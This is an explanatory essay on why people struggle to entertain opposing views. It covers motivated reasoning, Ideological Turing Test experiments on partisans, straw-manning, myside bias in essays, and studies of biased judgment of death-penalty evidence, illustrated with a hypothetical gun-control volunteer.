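# Why people struggle to entertain opposing viewpoints: motivated reasoning and identity investment in beliefs

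## What it means to entertain an opposing view

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, remembers or weighs evidence. Psychologists have debated it for decades, and political scientists, economists and philosophers have joined them, partly because it might explain why people who disagree about politics so rarely persuade each other. Many people make the stronger claim that those who care enough about a belief, or who belong to a group defined by it, can't entertain the opposing view at all.

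Entertaining a view means accurately representing it and the reasons for it, without having to accept it. People are invested in a belief when they stand to lose something by giving it up. People who make the popular claim that such investment prevents someone from entertaining opposing views often treat three abilities as one: stating the opposing case, judging it fairly, and changing one's mind in response.

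### Stating, judging and revising

Maria, a hypothetical volunteer for a gun-control group, thinks states should make it hard to get a permit to carry a concealed handgun. She is about to read the case against that view.

To state that case well, she has to put it in a way its supporters would recognise. They would probably accept something like this: criminals carry guns whatever the law says, so strict permit rules mostly disarm the people who obey them; a robber who can't tell who is armed has reason to hesitate; and someone who lives forty minutes from the nearest police station has to protect herself. They would not accept "gun owners love their toys more than other people's children". *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who set a very high standard: restating your opponents' view so well that they thank you and wish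 they had put it that way. The test in the paper's title, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib (2011), is whether a person can pass for a real believer.

Judging a view fairly means holding the evidence for and against it to the same standard, much as the idealised judge in *Being Open-minded about Open-mindedness* hears a new case impartially. Suppose Maria reads two studies of homicide rates after states loosened their permit rules. The studies use identical methods, but one finds that homicides rose and the other that they fell. When she reads the second, she notices that the states that loosened their rules differed in other ways from those that didn't. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to the first study, where it never occurs to her.

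Revising means changing her confidence by as much as the evidence warrants, which may not be much. One sound study against a dozen others should move her only slightly, and she may have revised well even if she still favours strict permits.

A person can state an opposing view well and still fail to judge it fairly. John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), recalls that Cicero studied his adversary's case at least as intensely as his own. Cicero did this to win in court, and an advocate can understand the other side's argument perfectly with no inclination to weigh it impartially. Maria may be in the same position. If she debates gun owners every week, she may recite their case better than most of them can and still dismiss each part of it on grounds she would never apply to her own. Mill wanted people both to know the opposing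 view in its "most plausible and persuasive form" and to attend "equally and impartially to both sides".

Maria can also judge an argument she couldn't have come up with herself when someone presents it to her, but she has to be able to follow it.

Philosophers who define open-mindedness tend to combine these abilities into one virtue. Daniel Cohen, whom Kwong (2015) quotes, includes listening carefully, taking what others say seriously and, where called for, adopting it. According to Philosophy News' *What is Open-mindedness*, Jason Baehr defines the open-minded person as one who sets aside a default standpoint to "take up or take seriously the merits of" another. The "or" joins two different abilities, since an actor can take up a standpoint without considering its merits. Hannon, in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, separates the abilities again, arguing that democratic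 deliberation is valuable because it helps people understand one another, and that such understanding doesn't have truth as its primary goal.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can entertain a claim without believing it. In *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, Kriegel (2013) treats entertaining as a mental act that takes no position on whether a proposition is true, but he discusses an opposing account by Mandelbaum, on which people instantly believe any proposition that comes to mind. If Mandelbaum is right, people can't think through the case against their own view without believing it, at least briefly. Kriegel replies that people can tell by introspection when they are only considering a claim. He adds that even if entertaining a claim causes belief in it, the two are still different things. The second reply seems better because it doesn't rely on introspection.

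A forum post, *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)*, raises a more troublesome objection, claiming that nobody could pass a complete test of this kind without actually agreeing with the opposing view. In such a test, Maria would face expert questioners for hours and have to answer every argument she would herself use for gun control, without tricks and without making her opponents look irrational. The objection has some force, because if she had a good answer to each of her own arguments, it would be odd for her to go on relying on them. But two people can know all the same arguments and replies and still disagree, because one of them gives more weight to the freedom to defend oneself, or began with different beliefs about how criminals behave. The objection also concerns an extreme level of mastery, well beyond ordinary competence at stating a view. Caplan counts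 it against a position when people can explain it correctly and still reject it, which presupposes that some people can.

### Motivated reasoning

Most later researchers start from the account of biased judgment that the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and she distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the correct conclusion, whatever it is, so they use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate to the problem. People with a directional goal want a particular conclusion, so they use those that seem most likely to produce it.

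But according to Kunda, people try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. When Maria builds her justification, she remembers the permit holder who shot a neighbour and the study that her group handed out last spring, but not the burglary that her cousin stopped with a pistol. She may also combine old beliefs into new ones, such as a theory about why people who carry guns get into more arguments. All this feels to Maria like a fair review of the evidence. She doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that with a different goal she might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, calls this an "illusion of objectivity". The illusion distinguishes motivated reasoning from lying, and it means that Maria's sincerity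 is no evidence that she has reasoned fairly.

Kunda suggested that wanting a particular conclusion may bias people's search for evidence simply by changing the question they ask. People testing a hypothesis tend to look for instances that fit it, so someone who asks "do strict permits save lives?" will look for cases in which they did, while someone who asks "do strict permits leave people defenceless?" will find a different set of cases. Kunda cautioned that the case for a biased memory search was "by no means ironclad".

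Wanting to be right doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. She argues that trying to be accurate reduces bias only if the person knows a better method, recognises that it is better, and can use it when needed. Someone who has never learned why a comparison between states can mislead can still be misled by one, however sincerely they want the truth.

The two goals can also coexist. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) argue in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that a person may badly want the correct answer and also badly want it to be a certain one. Some researchers instead treat the goals as opposite ends of a single scale. Reasoning towards accuracy is motivated as well, but most researchers reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which a directional goal dominates.

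Identity-protective cognition, a theory with its own body of tests, is the special case of motivated reasoning in which the goal is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of a group one belongs to. It isn't sharply distinct from other cases. In an example from Hutmacher and colleagues, a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy may resist the news because they enjoy coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how they think of themselves. They also note that gun regulation divides Americans along party lines but is much less polarised in many other countries, so guns themselves can't be what makes a belief about them a mark of group membership.

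Researchers have studied several kinds of investment, including group membership. When someone shares a belief with people whose respect she values, she risks losing that respect by dropping the belief. Another kind is strong feeling, as when someone who lost a relative to a shooting cares intensely about the outcome of a debate over guns. A third is an assigned role, as when a debating society or law firm gives someone a side to argue.

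### Bayes' rule

Kunda's theory had to meet an old objection. In the 1970s critics pointed out that researchers could reread every supposed case of motivated reasoning as honest inference by people who started from different beliefs. To see the force of this, one needs a standard for honest inference, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. In words: take how likely you thought a hypothesis was before, and adjust it by how much better the new evidence fits that hypothesis than it fits the alternative. In the form that Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, uses,

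posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves everything as it was.

Suppose Maria puts the odds that looser permit rules raise the homicide rate at 4 to 1 (80%). Her brother, who owns guns, puts them at 1 to 4 (20%). A new study finds no rise. They agree that this result is three times as likely if looser rules don't raise homicide as if they do, so the likelihood ratio for Maria's hypothesis is 1/3. Her odds fall to 4 to 3 (about 57%), and his fall to 1 to 12 (about 8%). Both gave the study the same weight and revised their odds as Bayes' rule requires. Maria still thinks she is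 probably right, so someone who asked her only for a yes or no would conclude that the study hadn't affected her view.

The rule doesn't specify where the likelihood ratio comes from. Kahan points out that people can base it on the quality of the evidence, on whether the evidence fits what they already believe, or on how accepting it would affect their alignment with their group. In each case they can still multiply correctly. If Maria decides that no competent researcher could have got such a result, she assigns a ratio of 1 and stays at 80%. But 1 would be the right ratio if she had read the same study a year ago, because her 80% would already take it into account.

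In these terms, judging means setting the likelihood ratio, and revising means multiplying the prior odds by it. Stating the rival case has no term of its own in the formula, but it helps Maria estimate P(E | not-H). To do that, she has to ask what she would expect to see if her opponents were right, and she will answer badly if she relies on a caricature of their position.

### Truth sensitivity and acceptance threshold

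Experimenters often have a record of which true and false statements each participant called true, but they rarely know anyone's likelihood ratios. Signal detection theory, a mathematical method for studying how people tell signals from noise, uses such a record to separate truth sensitivity from the acceptance threshold. Truth sensitivity is how well a person tells true statements from false ones. The acceptance threshold is how much apparent support the person demands before calling a statement true.

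Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, compute both from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that a person calls true, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false statements that the person calls true. Then

truth sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

acceptance threshold: c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge with a higher d′ discriminates better, and one with a higher c is more demanding.

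Say Maria judges 200 statements about guns. Half are congenial, meaning they agree with what she or her group believes, and half are uncongenial. In each half, 50 are true and 50 are false.

| Statements | True ones she calls true | False ones she calls true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 42 of 50 (84%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Uncongenial | 25 of 50 (50%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1.0 | +0.5 |

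Her truth sensitivity (d′) is the same in both rows, and she judges 67 of 100 statements correctly in each. But she calls 67 of the congenial statements true and only 33 of the uncongenial ones, because she has a lower threshold for accepting statements she likes. Gawronski and colleagues call this difference in thresholds partisan bias. If investment had damaged her ability to tell true uncongenial statements from false ones, d′ would be lower in the second row.

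We can't tell from the numbers why the thresholds differ. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible explanations. People may protect beliefs they cherish, or they may simply have strong prior beliefs that make conflicting statements seem less plausible.

### What would count as evidence

People can think poorly of the other side's arguments and refuse to change their minds, yet still be able to describe the other side's position accurately. Maria could produce every result in the table above and still state the case for concealed carry flawlessly. The claim that investment in a belief impairs this ability needs evidence of how well people can state the opposing case.

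The strongest evidence that investment in a belief makes opposing views harder to entertain would come from an experiment that gave some people an investment at random. Investment would be the likely cause if real opponents recognised their own view less often in those people's versions of it than in versions by uninvested people, and if the invested group did no worse on unrelated topics. Random assignment matters because committed people usually know more about their subject than indifferent people do, and in a simple comparison of activists with bystanders, that extra knowledge could hide a real impairment.

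The clearest evidence against the claim would be if heavily invested people stated the opposing case as recognisably as its supporters do, or as uninvested people with the same knowledge do, but still rated it as weak.

People may also state an opposing view poorly because they are unwilling to state it well. The psychologist Clark McCauley reports in *Stereotype Accuracy* (quoted in an Econlib post) that Dawes and colleagues (1972) saw two possible reasons why people describe opponents as more extreme than they are: information about moderate views is harder to take in, or exaggerating a position makes it easier to dismiss. If Maria writes a caricature when she has no incentive to be accurate and a recognisable account when someone pays her for accuracy, she had the ability all along.

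## How well people can state the other side's case

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in June 2011, after reading an interview with Paul Krugman, another economist. Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think because they listen, while conservatives can't do the same for liberals. He said fierce opponents of Keynesian economics (roughly, the view that governments should spend more in a slump) couldn't get a Keynesian argument "remotely right". Caplan, a libertarian, thought Krugman had it backwards, at least among academics. He wrote on Econlib that nobody gets a doctorate in economics from Princeton without learning basic Keynesian theory, but a liberal can easily get one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives.

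Caplan wanted to settle the matter with a contest based on Alan Turing's test. In Turing's version, a judge converses with an unseen human and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Caplan replaced the machine with an ideological opponent. He would join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He added that the contestants should be comparable, since people would learn little about liberals and conservatives from a match between Krugman and the talk-show host Glenn Beck.

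The legal scholar Ilya Somin tried to write as a liberal and judged his attempt not especially successful. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he points out that anyone who imitates a camp has to choose which of its members to imitate. Someone posing as a libertarian could believe in natural rights, like Robert Nozick, or defend free markets because they make people better off, like David Friedman. Some real libertarians will object to either version, but they would also object to some other real libertarians. Judges' rejection of an imitation therefore means little until we know how often they reject real members of the camp.

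To test how well people can state the other side's case, researchers collect statements from people who hold a view and from opponents pretending to hold it. Judges who hold that view then read the statements without knowing who wrote which. Researchers can count an imitation as a success if judges can't tell it from a real statement, or if judges agree with it as much as they agree with real ones.

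### Passing for an opponent

In 2019, Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran a test of the first sort on American partisans, which they describe in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned each person to write at least 100 words explaining either "I'm a Republican because..." or "I'm a Democrat because...", so about half had to pretend. The writers knew that readers would try to spot the fakes, and they earned a bonus if they convinced a majority of their readers. The researchers threw out only a few statements, such as unintelligible ones and obvious copies from the internet.

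Another 746 Democrats and Republicans then each read 16 statements, a mix of real and fake ones from both parties. They guessed which were real and could earn up to $4 for correct guesses. Democrats couldn't tell real Democrats from Republicans pretending to be Democrats, and Republicans did no better with supposed Republicans. The readers' d′ for telling real statements from fake ones was about zero, no better than chance. They called too many statements real, but they would still have accepted fewer fake statements than real ones if the fakes had been noticeably worse.

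Readers also rated how strongly each writer seemed to identify with each party, and fake Republicans seemed just as Republican as real ones. On average, then, the pretenders neither understated nor exaggerated the other side's view. But individual pretenders' predictions of how many readers they would fool were unrelated to how many they did fool.

Mastroianni and colleagues found that how strongly writers said they identified with their own party made no difference to how well they passed for supporters of the other. This is the most important result for the claim that investment keeps people from entertaining opposing views. Age, race, gender, education and the politics of the people around each participant each changed performance by no more than five percentage points.

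That is close to what we would expect if the claim were false. But party loyalty was not randomly assigned, so the strong partisans' greater knowledge of politics could be hiding an impairment. The readers could also easily have missed a small deficit, though they would surely have noticed if strong partisans had written crude caricatures.

Nichols ran several statistical models on the statements. Most did no better than the human readers, but a type of regression called the lasso sorted about 70% of the statements correctly, and it did better still when he combined it with BERT, a language model. The real and fake statements therefore differed in ways that people didn't detect. The researchers didn't identify the difference. Pretenders may have understood the position less well, or they may only have written in a different style. One visitor to an online version of the test recognised a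 real statement because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote. Somebody who knows the other party's reasons well might still not think to invent an anecdote.

Brand and colleagues judged people's accounts of each side's reasons by whether raters agreed with them. They recruited 600 people in the UK, 100 from each side of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each participant imagined chatting with someone on their own side and wrote three reasons that person might give, then did the same for someone on the other side. A separate group of 1,200 people rated the reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing which side the writers were on.

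The researchers set two criteria for passing in advance. An imitation met the absolute criterion if a real supporter of the position chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative criterion if its rating was at least as high as the average rating for real supporters' reasons, rounded to the nearest point on the scale. All the ratings below come from people who held the imitated position.

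| Who imitated whom | Real supporters' reasons, average rating | Imitations, average rating | Pass rate, relative | Pass rate, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| Leave voters as Remain voters | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |
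| Remain voters as Leave voters | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |

The two rows on veganism show why the pass mark matters. Non-vegans look far better at the task than vegans by the absolute criterion. But non-vegans are lukewarm about reasons for not being vegan, even when other non-vegans wrote them, so vegans had little chance of writing reasons that non-vegans would agree with. The difference disappears under the relative criterion, though vegans then only had to get non-vegans to "neither agree nor disagree".

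It's hard to say whether a pass rate of 54% is good, and Brand and colleagues leave open whether their figures are a surprising success or a surprising failure. Many real supporters' reasons must also fall below the average for their own side, so even a perfect mimic wouldn't score 100%. The average ratings are more informative. Imitations scored lower than real reasons in all six rows, but the gap was tiny for veganism, about a quarter of a point for Brexit, and between half and three quarters of a point for vaccines. People had a decent grasp of what the other side would agree with, though a somewhat worse one on vaccines.

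These ratings measure something narrower than Dennett's standard of restating a view so well that its holders thank you. The researchers deliberately asked participants what an opponent might say, rather than for the best argument, and asked raters whether they agreed with it, so a safe, familiar reason will pass.

The researchers also edited the imitations before anyone rated them, removing sarcasm and insults that many writers had added. One wrote that vaccine opponents were "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, and the raters saw "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." The editing was reasonable because mockery would have given the writers away. But a real opponent would have heard the mockery, and the writers had no reward for leaving it out.

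People who passed judged their opponents more mildly, though usually only a little. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, against 38% of those who failed. On veganism, the share who rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral went from 44% among those who failed to 70% among those who passed, but that was by the absolute criterion, which favours non-vegans. By the relative criterion it only went from 56% to 58%. So the headline of Petrova (2026), in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*, is true but makes the link sound stronger than it is. Nor do we know which way the link runs. Understanding opponents may make people kinder to them, or kinder people may try harder at the task. (Gamba (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, used the test as an intervention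 to reduce hostility.)

Brand and colleagues expected people who often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, to do better. They found no evidence of this, and on veganism such people did worse by the absolute criterion. If reading and arguing don't help much, the committed American partisans are a little less likely to have had a real impairment that they made up for with extra knowledge. But self-reported reading is a rough measure, and vegans probably talk about veganism more than other people do, which could explain the odd result.

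### Straw men and exaggeration

Other researchers have found people much worse at stating the other side's case. Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, asked partisans on both sides of the American health care debate to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the health insurance law of 2010, and gave them an incentive to do it well. He used language-processing algorithms to look for biases and blind spots in their descriptions. The partisans had a limited ability to imitate their opponents or to tell real arguments from imitations. Politically sophisticated people were better at representing their own side, but not the other.

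Yeomans found that when people imitated their opponents' arguments, the imitations were generally less extreme than the real ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a straw man. For example, a supporter of a law who has to speak for its critics might write that it costs too much, when many critics actually think it's an assault on their freedom. The supporter has still misrepresented the critics, perhaps by politely leaving out what they care about most.

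Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* recounts a 1972 experiment in which Robyn Dawes and two colleagues, Singer and Lemons, found some exaggeration of opposing views. They asked students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements about their own side. Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawkish statements written by doves as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of the 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dovish statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by fellow doves. The doves had clearly exaggerated the hawks' views, while the hawks had barely exaggerated the doves'. Without the hawks' statements about their own side for comparison, the 16 rejections would have looked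 like a much bigger failure.

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, borrowed this method for a much larger study. They gave 2,212 American visitors to a research website a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Participants answered some versions as themselves and others as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. They correctly predicted that liberals care more about harm and fairness, and that conservatives care more about the other three. But they greatly overestimated the differences. They predicted an average gap of 1.41 points on a six-point scale, while the actual gap was 0.57. Even people at the two ends of the political scale differed by only 0.98.

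Liberals, especially extreme liberals, exaggerated the moral differences between liberals and conservatives the most. When participants rated how relevant harm is to right and wrong, liberals and conservatives differed by 0.57 points. Conservatives predicted a gap of 0.58, and liberals predicted 1.78. The researchers caution against concluding that conservatives in general understand their opponents better, because conservatives who visit the study's website may know more liberals than other conservatives do.

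A good part of this error seems to come from stereotypes that liberals, conservatives and moderates share, rather than from hostility toward the other side. People exaggerated their own side's views as well. Liberals overstated how much liberals care about harm and fairness, and conservatives understated how much conservatives do. Moderates held the same stereotypes, though they have less reason to want either side to look bad. Graham and colleagues do cite one result that fits identity investment better. Judd and Park found in 1993 that Democrats and Republicans exaggerated the other party's positions more than their own party's, and that those who identified most strongly with their own party exaggerated most.

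Partisans can look even more ignorant in surveys. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* reports that people put the share of Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual at 32%, when it was 6%, and the share of Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year at 38%, when it was 2.2%. Democrats and Republicans also overestimate how much the other party dehumanises them and how willing its members are to use violence. In *Do you really believe that?*, partisans overestimated how much the two parties differ in their acceptance of real-world data.

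### Why the results conflict

Some of these results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. A Democrat trying to pass as a Republican needs to know what reasons Republicans give. The surveys test whether they know how many Republicans fit some description, and Graham's questionnaire tests whether they know how strongly the typical conservative feels. Maria, the gun-control volunteer, could accurately explain why someone might want to carry a pistol and still believe that most gun owners would abolish every permit rule. She'd be wrong about how common an extreme view is, which could seriously harm her politics, but that wouldn't mean she can't understand the case for concealed carry.

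Mastroianni and colleagues point out another weakness of the surveys. Researchers choose the questions, and they tend to choose interesting ones, which are often those that partisans will get badly wrong. Someone who wanted to show that the parties understand each other could choose different questions and publish just as many papers. There's no way to draw a random sample from all possible questions about Republicans. So we can trust a survey that finds people overestimate how many Republicans are rich, but we can't conclude from many such surveys how well Democrats know Republicans in general.

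Some respondents may not mean what they say. A Democrat who tells a researcher that the average Republican would do something monstrous may just be expressing dislike of Republicans. This is called expressive responding, and respondents lose no money by it when a survey pays the same for every answer. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reviews studies in which paying people for accuracy shrank partisan disagreement about facts, though by very different amounts.

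Whether a study rewards accuracy doesn't predict what it finds, so incentives don't account for the whole conflict between the findings. Writers in the American test earned a bonus for being convincing, and they wrote convincingly. But Yeomans also gave people an incentive, and they did badly, while Brand and colleagues paid a flat £1.75 and their participants did fairly well. Rewards may still matter within a study, but testing that would require running the same task with and without them.

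The choice of topic probably matters more. Brand and colleagues used the same method for every topic and got pass rates from 54% to 71%, although some of that spread comes from how warmly the raters felt about their own side's reasons. Health insurance is also a harder subject than party loyalty. Someone explaining why they are a Republican can choose the issue they know best, and almost everybody in America knows which party wants to restrict abortion. It is harder to avoid the gaps in your knowledge when you have to list the *most common* arguments against one particular law. Mastroianni and colleagues suggest that the difference in topic is one reason Yeomans and the British researchers disagree.

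Short texts also help impostors, because a hundred words of familiar talking points leave little room for mistakes and nobody can ask a follow-up question. In a later Econlib post (2011), Caplan listed the questions he thought would expose him if he posed as a liberal. He doesn't follow the news, so questions about current events could give him away. He expected to have trouble faking political moods such as ambivalence, or choosing the words that liberals currently use. He also feared that, if asked for arguments, he would get carried away and defend things that real liberals take for granted.

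That last mistake would reveal something about his understanding, because knowing opponents' views includes knowing what they consider too obvious to argue for. Ignorance of this week's political gossip wouldn't reveal anything about it. One of his readers complained that the test was starting to measure acting instead of whether people can explain their opponents' beliefs. A longer, interactive version would catch more pretenders, including some who understood the position very well. Some real believers would fail it too, since they might struggle to write a thousand convincing words about why they vote as they do.

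Length can't be the whole explanation, though. The reasons in the British study were short, and the opinion statements about Vietnam presumably were too, yet some groups did measurably worse than real supporters.

Yeomans and Mastroianni are closer together than their titles suggest. In both studies, readers had trouble telling real statements from imitations, but software found differences between them. Yeomans stressed those differences, while Mastroianni stressed how little people noticed them. Readers would have to be very good at judging an opponent's paragraph before they could use either result to conclude that the writer couldn't understand their position. Together, the studies support the more modest conclusion that most partisans can produce a version of the other side's case that ordinary members of that side would accept, though it is slightly off in ways that take a statistical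 model to detect.

### What people leave out

In all of these experiments, participants were asked to present the other side's views. People often don't do this in ordinary arguments, where nobody asks them to. Psychologists use the term myside bias for producing, seeking or favouring reasons for one's own side while neglecting those for the other.

Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, studied myside bias in persuasive essays. They counted an essay as biased only if it never mentioned the other side, even to rebut it. Giving more reasons for one's own side didn't count, since that is the purpose of a persuasive essay. In their earlier research, between half and two thirds of college students had consistently written biased essays. By contrast, the great majority of the 35 published essays and editorials by professional writers that they examined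 mentioned opposing arguments, usually to rebut them.

To find out why students leave out the other side, researchers asked 86 of them to write an essay for or against a proposal that almost none of them would like. It would require every student at the university to take two years of mathematics, including calculus, and only two of the 86 were in favour. Before writing, the students could read and take notes on 16 short web pages, eight for the proposal and eight against. The researchers assigned each student a side at random, telling some before they started reading and others only afterwards. They also told half of the students to read as much or as little as they liked, and the other half to read enough to get "a balanced understanding of the issue", including both sides.

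Half of the students who could read as they liked wrote essays that never mentioned the other side, compared with 27.5% of those who were told to read in a balanced way. The effect came entirely from students who were arguing for what they believed, that mathematics shouldn't be compulsory. The share of these students who never mentioned the other side fell from 56% to 11%. The share was 43% with or without the instruction among students who had to argue for compulsory mathematics.

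The students read the other side's arguments but passed over them as useless for the task. All but one looked at some of these arguments, and on average they opened about seven of the eight opposing pages. The omissions often began in their notes. Among students who knew their side in advance and weren't told to be balanced, 42% took no notes on the other side's arguments, compared with 4% of everyone else.

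Some of the students who left out the other side can't have been protecting their own beliefs. Those who argued for compulsory mathematics thought it was a bad idea, so the "other side" was their own opinion. They were surely able to state it, yet 43% of them left it out. Wolfe and Britt attribute the omissions to mistaken ideas about what makes a good argument. Students who thought that a good argument should cover the other side included it 72% of the time, compared with 48% for the rest. Those who left it out were also more than twice as likely to describe a good argument in terms of "facts", which suggests they thought the side with the most facts wins.

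In a second experiment, 84 students read a text meant to correct that idea. The text, "More Than Just the Facts", explained why facts alone don't make an argument. Reading it reduced the bias among students who were already good at arguing but increased it among those who weren't.

Essays about a mathematics requirement are limited evidence of how people think about gun control or abortion, because hardly anyone builds an identity around opposing such a requirement. The experiment was also small, with only about ten students in each combination of conditions, so the fall from 56% to 11% could easily be smaller in a repeat. A student who leaves an argument out of an essay may also have considered it carefully.

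Older research on people reasoning without an audience to persuade found a similar imbalance. Wolfe and Britt report that when Toplak and Stanovich asked undergraduates for arguments on both sides of three issues, the students consistently came up with more for their own side. Perkins and colleagues found that people who scored higher on an intelligence test produced more arguments for their own side but hardly any more for the other. That resembles what Yeomans found about political sophistication. It's hard to explain as a lack of intelligence, since clever people could presumably think of more opposing arguments if they tried. It seems more likely that they stop looking sooner, though counts of arguments can't rule out that the opposing ones are just harder to think of.

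When asked, most people can describe a familiar opposing view in a way its supporters would accept, and strong partisans seem to manage about as well as weak ones. Many never do so unless asked, so the main problem seems to be that people don't use this ability. But the ability also has limits. People misjudge how strongly their opponents feel and how many of them hold extreme views, and on harder subjects such as health insurance they miss arguments that matter to the other side. A deeper inability might still appear in a longer test, since nobody in these experiments had to defend an opponent's view for an hour against real believers, as Caplan wanted. Participants could also write a good paragraph for the other side without deciding whether any of it was right.

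## How people judge arguments they disagree with

The best-known evidence that people judge opposing arguments unfairly comes from an experiment on the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

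One of the invented studies compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Some students read that the before-and-after comparison had found a deterrent effect, and others read that the comparison of neighbours had, so neither side consistently had the better method. The students first saw only a study's result. They then read about its method, the criticisms of it and the authors' replies, and rated the study on a scale from −8 to 8.

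| | Supporters' average rating | Opponents' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| How well done: study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Each side thought the study that supported its view was more convincing and better done. This is the prior-belief effect, in which people judge arguments for what they already believe to be stronger than equally good arguments against it. The opponents rated the study that supported their view about neutral, so their bias consisted mostly of judging the other study harshly.

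The experiment is also famous because reading the same balanced pair of studies apparently moved supporters and opponents of the death penalty further apart. When Lord and colleagues asked the students how their attitudes had changed, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against.

At first, when the students saw only a study's result, both groups reported moving toward that result, whichever side it supported. After they read about the methods and the criticisms, each group said that even the study that opposed its original view had strengthened that view. Lord and colleagues had given the students objections to every study, which may have encouraged them to argue back more than they otherwise would have.

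### Whether mixed evidence pushes people apart

Students who say that their attitudes have changed may be wrong, or may be using the question to repeat which side they are on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies of this kind and found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. They also found polarisation on capital punishment, but in the changes people reported. Guess and Coppock (2018) write in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that no replication has found polarisation by measuring attitudes before and after the reading and calculating the difference.

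Researchers can also mistake other changes for polarisation. Someone who had no opinion about the death penalty and now leans slightly against it has moved away from the middle without becoming radical. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao distinguish this pattern from real polarisation, in which a moderate becomes more extreme. They found that real polarisation does happen when people examine mixed evidence, but not often.

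A more basic problem with the original experiment was that everyone read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no way to tell what effect the evidence had. Guess and Coppock updated the old materials and fixed this problem by randomly assigning people to different pairs of reports. Some read two reports that the death penalty reduces crime, some read two that it increases crime, and others read one of each or a pair that included an inconclusive report. The study had 686 participants, according to *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the paper.

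Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both changed their beliefs in response to the evidence. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, people who read two reports favouring deterrence ended up about one point higher than people who read two reports against it, and the gap was nearly the same for both groups. If anything, reports that contradicted people's views had more effect than reports that agreed with them. Each report that the death penalty increases crime lowered supporters' belief in deterrence by 0.36 points, while each report that it reduces crime raised it by only 0.12. Among opponents, a report that contradicted their view shifted belief by 0.31 points and one that agreed with it by 0.20. We'd expect the reverse if people accepted the evidence they liked and ignored the rest. One likely reason is that supporters were already near the top of the scale, so they had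 little room to rise. They may also have heard the evidence for their view before.

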